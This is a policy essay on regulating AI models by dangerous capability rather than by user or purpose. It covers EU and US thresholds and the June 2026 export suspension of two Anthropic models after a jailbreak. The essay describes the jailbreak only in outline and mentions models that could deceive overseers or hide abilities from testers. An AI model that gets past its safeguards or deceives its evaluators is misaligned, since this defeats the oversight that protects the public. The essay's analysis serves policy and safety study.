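# Designating AI Models by Dangerous Capability Instead of by User or Purpose

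## What it means to designate a model by capability

Designation by capability means that a government or company places an artificial intelligence (AI) model in a special category because of what the model can do, regardless of who uses it or what it was built for. The category carries extra duties, such as safety testing before release, tighter security or notice to a public authority. Many older technology controls depend instead on the user or the purpose. For example, an export office asks who will receive a machine and what they will do with it, under rules that lawyers call end-user and end-use controls.

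### General-purpose models and their weights

The products in question are general-purpose models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses the term for AI that can perform a variety of tasks, unlike narrow AI, which might only play chess or only rank search results. American texts often use "foundation model" to mean much the same thing.

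Developers build a network of simple connected units and show it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, rather than writing instructions for each of these tasks. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. These strengths are numbers called weights, and by the end of training they contain nearly everything the model has learned. Bengio and colleagues report that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs about as much as copying any other large file. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model or change it by training it further. Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while developers of open-weight models post the weights for anyone to download.

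Most people use AI only through a system, in which a developer has combined one or more models with a chat window, web access and filters. GPT-5, for example, is a model, and ChatGPT is the system around it. The distinction has legal consequences because designations by capability apply to the model, while many of the protections are built into the system.

A model's weights have no separate medical and military parts. A model that can spot a mistake in program code can help a hospital's technicians fix it, help an army protect its networks, or help a thief break in. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), addresses all three uses. It directs officials to help operators such as rural hospitals obtain cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. It also directs the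 Secretary of War to prioritise defending military information systems, and the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

### Four facts a rule can depend on

A legislator can regulate such a model based on who uses it, what they use it for, what it can do, or what went into making it. A hypothetical case shows how much the results differ.

Suppose a company of 150 people trains a language model, Alder, with 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Alder summarises patient records, drafts supply plans and writes software. It is also good at finding flaws in other people's software and writing working code to exploit them, though the company never set out to teach it this. Three customers use it over the internet: a hospital, the company's home country's army, and an extortion gang that signed up through a front company.

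A rule about users requires the company, or a licensing office, to find out who each customer is. The hospital and the army pass, though a foreign army might not. The gang passes as long as its front company does. The rule gives Alder itself no legal status, so the company could offer it to anyone on the approved list without testing it.

Much product law is based on purpose. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A legislator who regulates by purpose might attach heavy duties to Alder when it ranks emergency patients and none when it drafts the hospital's newsletter. The army's planning tool would fall under whatever the law provides for military uses. The gang's purpose doesn't appear in anyone's documentation,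 and the authorities learn of it after the gang has acted.

Under a capability rule, somebody tests Alder. If it breaks into enough practice systems, the company takes on the extra duties for the whole model, even if the hospital is its only customer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives a precedent from consumer law, the United States' limit of 100 parts per million of lead in accessible parts of children's products. A laboratory can check whether a product meets the limit without knowing who will use it.

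The remaining option is to measure what went into the model, which can be data, money or, most often, training compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Alder's 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP put it above the default threshold of 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act and below the threshold of 10²⁶ in a 2023 American executive order. Neither result depends on whether Alder can break into computer systems. Compute is used as a proxy for dangerous capability because it is easier to count.

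Bommasani and colleagues compare possible lines by when the relevant fact is first known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. For Alder, the answers on timing and checking are roughly these:

| The rule depends on | When the fact is first known | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | At each sale or sign-up | Customer records, but only while the company controls access |
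| What they use it for | Stated purpose before release, actual use only afterwards | Manuals and sales material, then monitoring of use |
| What it can do | When testers have a trained model | The test itself, by repeating it |
| What went into it | Before training, as an estimate from the budget | For compute, the records of data-centre operators; for data, often nothing |

The timing of designation limits what a rule can require. If the company learns only after training that Alder is over the line, it is too late to require the company to choose its training data carefully. Designations also need checking, because companies have reasons to conclude that a rule doesn't cover them. Bommasani and colleagues point to earlier AI policy in New York, where companies decided for themselves whether the rule applied. The result was widespread "null compliance," in which companies published nothing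 and outsiders could not tell whether they should have.

Compute is much easier to measure than dangerous capability, because fairly authoritative methods exist for counting compute and no method for measuring dangerous capability is as widely accepted yet. The argument for using capability is that it is closer to what legislators care about. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that if the aim is to discourage misuse of abilities that can do good or harm, it may be appropriate to sort models by their test results for those abilities, and that legislators should use a proxy only for practical reasons.

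### Capability, propensity and risk

Alder can write a working break-in. Whether it will do so when asked, and whether anyone then comes to harm, are separate matters.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) says that a model has a capability if it would usually succeed at the task if it tried, barring unfavourable conditions. Its propensities are its behavioural tendencies. A model may be able to teach someone to make a biological weapon and still refrain from doing so. Such a model has a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could contribute to severe harm, without the propensity to use it.

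Most of the difficulty comes from the words "if it tried." *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it, and testers see only performance. A model that refuses or gives up early gets the same score as one that is unable. Propensity also affects scores in subtler ways. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. The paper also introduces tests of tendencies such as risk aversion, and reports that models with similar abilities performed differently, in predictable ways, when their tendencies differed.

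A high general score is also a poor guide to how a model will behave. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' positions on a popular ranking of general language ability with a measure of how safely they behaved when harmful actions were open to them. The correlation was about 0.10, close to none. General language ability differs from dangerous capabilities such as skill at break-ins, so the result leaves open how dangerous capability and propensity are related. It is still a reason not to assume that the most able models behave best or worst.

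Risk is a broader concept still. In the AI Act it means the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and both depend on facts outside the model. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the part of the EU's code that concerns the most advanced models, lists capabilities, propensities, and other sources of large-scale risk separately. The last list includes the tools a model can reach, how the developer releases it, how many people use it, the balance between attack and defence, and the number, capacity and motivation of the people who might misuse it. The risk from Alder would fall if every hospital in the country repaired the flaws that Alder can find, and would rise if somebody stole the weights, but Alder's capability would stay the same in both cases.

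A capability designation is meant to measure the first of these three things. The American definition of 2023 makes this explicit. According to the *Glossary* of NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications policy, a model meets the definition even if its developer supplies it with technical safeguards. These are measures in or around a model that keep users from its dangerous capabilities, such as training that makes Alder decline to attack a hospital or a filter that blocks the request before it reaches Alder. European thresholds are meant to indicate more than capability. According to a recital in *AI Act Documents*, an online edition of the EU's AI Act, they should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk, the Act's term for certain large-scale harms. A test of the model alone cannot predict that risk, because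 systemic risk increases with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, according to the European Commission's text of *Recital 110*.

One objection is that capability is the wrong thing to measure. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young expect propensities, or what models tend to do, to matter more over time because lack of ability will prevent fewer and fewer dangerous behaviours. The objection seems right for harms that a model might cause on its own initiative, but it is weaker for deliberate misuse. People who hold the weights can remove superficial safeguards and customise the model, and a refusal that further training can erase gives little protection. Propensity is also no easier to test than capability. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young themselves complain that the usual method, asking a model what it would do in a described situation, is a poor guide to what it does when it has tools and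 can act.

### From a test result to a designation

A capability evaluation is a test or set of tests meant to show whether a model has a given ability. To find out whether Alder is dangerous, for example, testers might give it 50 practice networks to break into. On Monday they simply ask it to, and Alder gets into 4, mostly because it refuses to try the others. On Tuesday they use a version that the company has not trained to refuse, supply the software a professional intruder would have, and allow ten attempts at each network. Alder gets into 31, although it is no more capable than it was on Monday. The effort to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and the code of practice calls for developers to match the elicitation that the relevant misusers could manage.

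The number of networks Alder breaks into by itself does not show how much it would help a particular person. To measure this, testers compare people who have the model with people who have only, say, the internet. The difference in their results is called uplift. If novices with Alder get into 9 of 20 networks and novices without it get into 8, the uplift is small, however well the model does by itself.

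To designate a model by capability, someone has to choose a capability threshold, the level of ability at which extra duties begin. "Gets into 25 of the 50 networks" is an absolute threshold, which stays the same regardless of what other models can do. Alder falls short of it on Monday's evidence but meets it on Tuesday's. "Gets into as many as the best model on the market" is a relative threshold, so Alder could drop out of the category without changing, because a rival had improved. The AI Act uses a relative definition of "high-impact capabilities", comparing a model with the most advanced ones.

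Real results can be just as hard to classify. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a model for writing software, includes scores on VCT, a test of practical virology. Human experts scored 22%, and Qwen3-Coder, one of the models in the comparison, scored 25.7%, plus or minus 8 points. A threshold set at "expert level" would fall within that margin, so it would be unclear whether Qwen3-Coder had crossed it.

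### Designations in use, and agreements between states

US presidents have designated models by capability in two executive orders. The first, issued in 2023 and since rescinded, did so for models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, and the second, in 2026, for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The EU's AI Act has a category of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and the European Commission says the duties for this category concern only a small number of providers. Developers also designate their own models, through published policies that set out which protective steps they will take when a model reaches a given level of ability. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025.

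All of these operate within one legal order or one company, where some authority can settle a doubtful case. But states that made promises to each other about models above a capability threshold would each have to be able to test the other's models, or trust someone who had, and agree on which models were above it. The threshold would also have to keep identifying the same kind of model for some years after they signed.

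There are reasons to doubt that dangerous capability can be measured well enough, or that the threshold can stay fixed for long enough, for states to bind one another by it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It also says that countries may find it in their interest to warn one another about a dangerous new system, but that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. The American test process of 2026 is classified, and the White House lets the director of the National Security Agency decide where the threshold lies, a decision no foreign government could easily audit. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to be ready to change the threshold's metric as well as its value. A legislature can do that by amending a statute, whereas parties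 to a treaty would have to negotiate again.

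## Why rules based on user or purpose fit general-purpose models badly

American export law shows what rules based on user or purpose require of a seller. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled products, many described by their technical performance. It also enforces end-use and end-user controls, which can apply to products that are not on the list.

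### What an exporter has to find out

The uses that concern BIS include nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, certain military purposes and some semiconductor manufacturing. BIS also keeps lists of users, such as the Entity List, which names organisations whose activities the government considers contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests. Each entry states which products need a licence.

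Suppose a manufacturer receives an order for a measuring instrument from a trading company abroad. The manufacturer checks the lists for the buyer's name and asks what the instrument is for. BIS also tells exporters to look for "red flags", abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper use, user or destination. A buyer with no laboratory for the instrument might be a red flag.

The manufacturer needs a licence if it has "knowledge" of a forbidden use. The export rules define that word broadly to include awareness that such a use is highly probable, according to the definition quoted on the law school blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement. Officials can infer that awareness if the manufacturer consciously disregards the facts, so it can't protect itself by not asking.

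One of these controls, BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, later became important for AI. It covers "military-intelligence" uses and users in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela, Iran, North Korea and several other countries. The users are the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. The uses are work on weapons and other military items, from development to repair, in support of those organisations. An exporter who knows a product is going to such a user or use needs a licence, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial.

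Exporters normally make this judgement themselves. But BIS can send a company an "is informed" notice, telling it that specific exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to one of these users or uses. The company then needs the licence regardless of what it knew before, and it must halt any shipment already in transit.

A listed company can get around a list of names by buying through an affiliate. BIS wrote a rule applying its lists to certain affiliates, but the government suspended it in November 2025 and later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to the compliance company Kharon. Even with such gaps, the system makes sense for a product with few buyers, a delivery address and a use that the buyer can state in advance.

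### What changes with a general-purpose model

Customers of Alder, the hypothetical model with a hospital, an army and an extortion gang among its customers, choose their purpose after they have access and can change it with every request. The hospital might open an account to draft letters and use it a month later to look for flaws in its own network. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that one model can support scientific research, intelligence analysis and military planning at the same time, for thousands or millions of users. The export rules depend on what the seller knows at the time of export, and the seller knows very little when a customer opens an account. If every answer counts as a new export, the seller would have to judge the purpose of every request.

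Often the developer can't see who the users are either. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* lists indirect ways people reach a model, including internal company tools, sales platforms, coding software and autonomous agents. Some of this software switches to the newest model automatically, so an employee could be using a controlled model without knowing it. The developer's customer is the business that built the tool, whose users may include contractors in other countries.

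Even this much control disappears once somebody else has the weights. The buyer of a measuring instrument can promise not to use it for weapons, and there is only one instrument to track. But weights are easy to copy, and the people who receive the copies have promised the developer nothing. American law does little to track the copies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the export rules exempt widely disseminated software, and Reddie says open-weight models have so far escaped licensing because nobody can contain them after publication. Controls on users are therefore weakest for open-weight models, which also have the safeguards that are easiest to remove.

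A request can also look the same whether its purpose is good or bad, because repairing a security flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from the American developer Anthropic, describes filters for its model Claude Fable 5 that block cybersecurity requests when the purpose is ambiguous, along with many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic accepted these errors in order to catch more of the harmful requests. An export office would have even less evidence of purpose, because it sees an application form rather than the requests themselves.

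### The order of 12 June 2026

Fable 5 was also one of two models covered by the first US attempt to control access to an AI model through export law. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government, which approved its release.

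Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak that bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told officials. The administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that immediately required it to have a licence to export either model to any other country or to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on the power to send notices under 15 CFR 744.22, the rule on military-intelligence uses and users, and on 50 USC 4817(b)(1), which authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.

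Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including American customers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a leading tester of advanced models, also lost access while it was evaluating the two models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Officials were worried about a capability. People who got past the safeguards might use the model to find unknown flaws in software and write working code to exploit them. The rule that Lutnick invoked depends instead on whether a product is likely to end up with an organisation such as the GRU. Mayer Brown accepts that this risk had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. But the firm says that nobody had ever used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.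 The order applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a Russian intelligence officer. According to Harvard Law Review, Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

A narrower order that required a licence only for listed users would probably have missed an intelligence officer, who would be unlikely to sign up under their own name. Commerce excluded all foreigners to keep such officers out. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it blocked everyone, and in practice the order restricted two models rather than a particular group of users.

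Lutnick's letter still wasn't fully a capability designation, because he named the models without stating what level of capability had qualified them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the letter "standardless". On 18 June, four members of Congress wrote to ask Lutnick whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had evaluated all models against one standard, and what criteria it would use to lift the requirement (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish a general control later, once it has identified the technical parameters of the models that concern it.

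Without a stated standard, it was also hard to rule out that the order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities, and that Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, celebrated the order. If Commerce had stated a threshold, outsiders could have checked whether a rival's model also exceeded it.

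The government's defenders have a reasonable argument about timing. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless describes a fast, sweeping suspension as the conservative choice, because officials can stop the exports first and settle the technical dispute later. If the safeguards had failed, keeping the model available during the dispute would have left it open to misuse. The official who spoke to Axios wanted the model locked down only until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Rozenshtein reports that Trump adviser David Sacks described the order as a reluctant last resort, saying that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable.

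Anthropic used tests to dispute the claim about a weapon. It said the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In its tests, less capable models, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight other models that Anthropic names in its report, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, foreign military intelligence could already have got the reported results from other models, including one made by a Chinese company. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, iTnews reported.

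Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, which covers only the results in Amazon's report. More skilled people might have got something worse out of Fable 5 with the same technique, although Anthropic says it exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. On the day of the order, Anthropic also argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It said that if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, releases would essentially stop across the industry. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that the process was statutory, transparent and grounded in technical facts.

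The tests are better evidence about the jailbreak than about the model. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 is the same underlying model. A capability rule that disregards safeguards, like the 2023 American definition, could have covered both before release, whether or not anyone had found a jailbreak. Officials and the company would then have been arguing only about whether the safeguards were good enough. That would still have been difficult because, according to Anthropic, there is no agreed scale for jailbreak severity. The company is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and one proposed criterion is how much more a jailbreak lets the user do than existing tools already allow.

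The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

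By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised the government expanded early access to future models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. The legal language was still about where the models might end up, but the main technical change in those two weeks was to the safeguards, and Anthropic had not gained a way to tell one foreign user from another.

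### Whether using a model is an export

The order also rested on an uncertain reading of the law. Export controls traditionally apply when something crosses a border, and users of Fable 5 never receive its weights. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as expanding laws on the transfer of sensitive technology to cover the use of a model.

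Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The dispute is over whether a model's reply to a user releases either. That is doubtful, according to the Harvard Law Review, because the user sees neither the weights nor the source code. BIS has said that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown also cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which say that remote use of cloud software is not an export when the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked this power.

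The government could reply that using a model is a way of copying it, because people can send it a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that people can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that version. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction doesn't make sharing ordinary software a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make giving access to a model one.

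Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, based on the model's answers instead of the model itself. Export law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might be controlled technology. The user receives the answer, so there is no doubt that it was released. However, Lutnick's order did not mention answers or name any controlled item they might help develop. Officials applying this theory would also have to test the model's capabilities to establish what answers it can give.

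Controlling the weights would be legally simpler. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of some models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. As Rozenshtein notes, such a control would not apply to ordinary users of a model that stays on its developer's servers. It would still restrict the developer's foreign employees, perhaps including the researchers who could fix the problem that worries the government.

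Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government over the order on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, DC. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada, who had lost access to Fable 5. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. It argues that the order goes beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and that no current export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so the court may have nothing left to decide. No ruling or dismissal had been reported by early December 2026.

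### The case for regulating uses

The June order can also support an argument against singling out models at all. There is a strong case for governments to regulate what people do with models instead of the models themselves.

Harm depends on context, since the same answer from Alder can help the hospital or the gang. Reddie thinks the most strategically relevant risks of advanced AI come from use rather than possession. Extra duties on Alder would burden the hospital as well as the gang. In June the burden fell on Legion and on people defending computer networks, none of whom had done anything wrong.

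Existing laws cover many of the people who misuse models. Extortion and breaking into computers are crimes whatever tools the criminal uses, so a prosecutor doesn't have to show that a model is above any threshold, and legislators don't have to revise these laws whenever a better model appears. The president's executive order of June 2026 relies partly on such laws.

Better defences may also do more good than restrictions on any one model. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A hospital that has repaired a flaw is safe from attacks on it, whether the attacker uses Fable 5, Kimi or no AI.

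For a biased hiring tool or bad medical advice, the setting matters more than the model's peak ability, so a rule about use is the natural choice. Restricting one model protects almost nobody when weaker models can already do the same thing, as Anthropic found for the flaws in Amazon's report. Defences also work against foreign and open-weight models that a national designation may not reach.

The argument for relying on prosecution is weaker for harms that are severe and hard to reverse. Prosecutors act after an attack, and imprisoning someone who used a model to make and release a pathogen would not help the people already infected. Prosecutors also need suspects the police can identify and arrest, which mostly rules out foreign intelligence officers and gangs abroad.

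To enforce a rule about use, Reddie notes, developers must also monitor users, judge their intent and intervene when they suspect misuse. This makes private companies the gatekeepers of a strategically important technology, although their commercial interests may not match the public's. Monitoring also burdens customers. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and admits that this has hurt it with customers. Legislators would hardly want the same surveillance for every chatbot, and to decide which models justify it, they would have to consider what the models can do. If a developer posts a model's weights for anyone to download, it can no longer see how people use the model.

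Resilience and capability tests are compatible, because defenders also need to know what models can do. A hospital can't fix all its software at once, so it helps to know which kinds of flaw a new model can find and how soon attackers are likely to have something similar. Testers can learn this by examining the model, preferably before its release.

Rules about users can still be useful after a capability test has shown which models need them. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos 5 to selected partners and the more heavily protected Fable 5 to everyone else. Lutnick's letter of 26 June similarly listed approved organisations. Such a list is manageable when it is short and the developer still controls the weights.

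## The American definitions of 2023 and 2026

Two American presidents have defined a category of AI models by dangerous capability. President Biden's order of October 2023 publicly described "dual-use foundation models" in some detail, but officials never used a capability test to decide which models were subject to its reporting requirements. President Trump's order of June 2026 uses a classified test to identify "covered frontier models" by how well they can break into computers.

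### The "dual-use foundation model"

Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a dual-use foundation model by five features, all of them required. The first four describe a kind of software, and only the last concerns danger.

The model must have been trained on broad data, such as a mix of websites, books and program code. A model trained only on chest X-rays doesn't qualify. The order gives no measure of breadth for the cases in between.

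The model must "generally" use self-supervision, a training method that doesn't require people to label examples by hand. The training program hides the next word of a sentence, has the model predict it, and compares the prediction with the real word. Developers usually add other kinds of training afterwards, such as rewarding good answers, and the word "generally" presumably keeps models trained this way inside the definition.

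To meet the order's definition, a model must contain at least tens of billions of parameters, which here means weights. The order doesn't give an exact number. Size is an odd requirement in a definition about capability. If Alder, the hypothetical model that is good at breaking into networks, had 9 billion weights, it would fall outside the definition regardless of its skill. Developers can also use distillation to pass some of a large model's skills to a small one.

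The model must be useful across a wide range of contexts, which limits the definition to general-purpose models. A model that only designs proteins would probably fall outside it, even if some of the proteins it designed were toxic.

The danger clause covers a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Because the clause attributes the risk to the task, an official applying it would have to find out whether Alder is good at break-ins, but wouldn't have to estimate how likely anyone is to use Alder for one.

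"Could be easily modified" extends the definition beyond the model the developer built. Somebody might train Alder further so that it stops refusing, connect it to hacking software, or give it thousands of examples of successful attacks. The order doesn't specify who must find the change easy, or how much time and money they may spend. Testers got 31 break-ins out of 50 from a version of Alder without refusal training, and that result seems to count. If specialists then spent $200,000 and three months on further training, and Alder got into 45, it would be unclear whether that modification was easy. The order also gives no number for "high levels of performance", and if the threshold were high enough, whether the modification was easy could determine whether Alder meets the definition.

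The order gives three examples of what such a model might do:

- It might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets.
- It might permit the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

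The weapons example covers help given to people without training. A model that saved a professional chemist a month of work wouldn't fit it, but might still meet the general wording of the definition, because the examples aren't exhaustive. The cyber example is close to a description of Alder. The control example is the hardest to test. It leaves unclear whether the model or its user does the evading, and a model that can deceive its overseers might also be able to hide that ability from testers.

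### The weights or the safeguarded product

Under the last sentence of the definition, a model still qualifies if its developer adds safeguards. The order also defines models and systems separately. A filter on users' requests is part of the system, so it does not affect whether the model qualifies.

Refusal training is a harder case because it changes the weights themselves. A company could argue that Alder's current weights don't perform well at attacking hospitals because the model refuses to try. But refusals are a technical safeguard, and the last sentence of the order's definition says to disregard those. If further training can easily remove the refusals, the "easily modified" clause applies as well. Together, these provisions designate the weights according to the most that someone could readily get out of them, regardless of how the finished product behaves.

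There are good reasons to assess a model without its filters. A thief who copies the weights doesn't copy the filters, employees may be able to use the model without them, and outsiders sometimes find ways around them. Testers can also examine the weights before there is any product, and their result stays the same when the company adjusts a filter, which it may do every week.

The case for designating the product is that most people can reach only the product. If Alder's company spends millions on filters that work, and a rival offers an equally capable model with none, designating the weights treats both companies alike. In June 2026 the government used export law to restrict Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one underlying model. Designating the weights would cover both or neither, while designating the product might cover only the lightly protected Mythos 5, until someone found a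 jailbreak for Fable 5.

It seems best to base some decisions on the weights alone and others on the product with its safeguards. The weights are the right basis for deciding which models a developer must test thoroughly and guard against theft, since safeguards on the product don't reduce what a thief would gain. Whether the public may use a model depends on the safeguards too. The 2023 order didn't require a choice between the two bases, because it mainly required companies to report on these models, and a company could comply and still release what it liked.

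### From the definition to the reporting duty

Reporting requirements depended on training compute rather than on the definition. Companies had to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. These thresholds applied until the Commerce Department set other technical conditions. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) also gives the earlier federal threshold as 10²⁶ operations.

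Companies had to report their training activities, how they protected the weights, and how their models did in safety tests. Only companies already over the compute threshold had to report, and a test result never put a model over that threshold.

The compute triggers produced errors in both directions. Alder, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, needed no report even if it met every part of the definition, while a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations needed one even if it failed every dangerous task. The biological trigger fitted the definition worst. A model trained mainly on DNA has not learned from broad data and may be useless outside biology, so its developer could owe reports even though it was not a dual-use foundation model. The lower threshold is sensible if a specialised biology model can be dangerous with a thousandth of the compute, but it means the drafters wanted to watch some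 models that their definition left out.

In September 2024 BIS, the Commerce Department's export office, proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. Companies would have reported on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters. BIS never issued a final version.

The order had also asked the Commerce Department about open-weight models. Its telecommunications agency, NTIA, answered in July 2024 that the evidence didn't justify restricting them at that time. NTIA proposed that the government monitor them by collecting evidence about their capabilities and risks, judging it against stated thresholds, and acting if a model crossed one. This was closer to designation by capability than the reporting duty was, because officials would have had to examine what the models could do. They had little time to build such a system before Trump rescinded the whole order on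 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A week earlier, BIS had created an export classification for model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published them. The government regulated the weights directly and openly used compute to select them. Most of the rule's requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, but the Commerce Department announced two days earlier that it would not enforce the rule.

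In 2026, after the order had ended, the online glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still gave the 2023 definition of *dual-use foundation model* word for word, including the sentence on safeguards. The glossary takes the definition from a NIST publication, and the definition no longer triggers any duty under the order.

### The "covered frontier model"

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, does not describe the models it covers. According to the White House text, three departments had 60 days to create a way of finding them: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA is an intelligence agency, while CISA helps civilian agencies and companies protect their networks. The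 2023 order gave NIST the job of writing testing guidelines, but NIST is now one of the bodies the three departments consult.

The departments must build a classified benchmarking process that assesses the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The text no longer mentions weapons of mass destruction or loss of human control. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but was poor at breaking into computer systems, would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as continuing a shift away from AI safety, meaning a model's alignment with human values, and towards security against threats such as cyberattacks.

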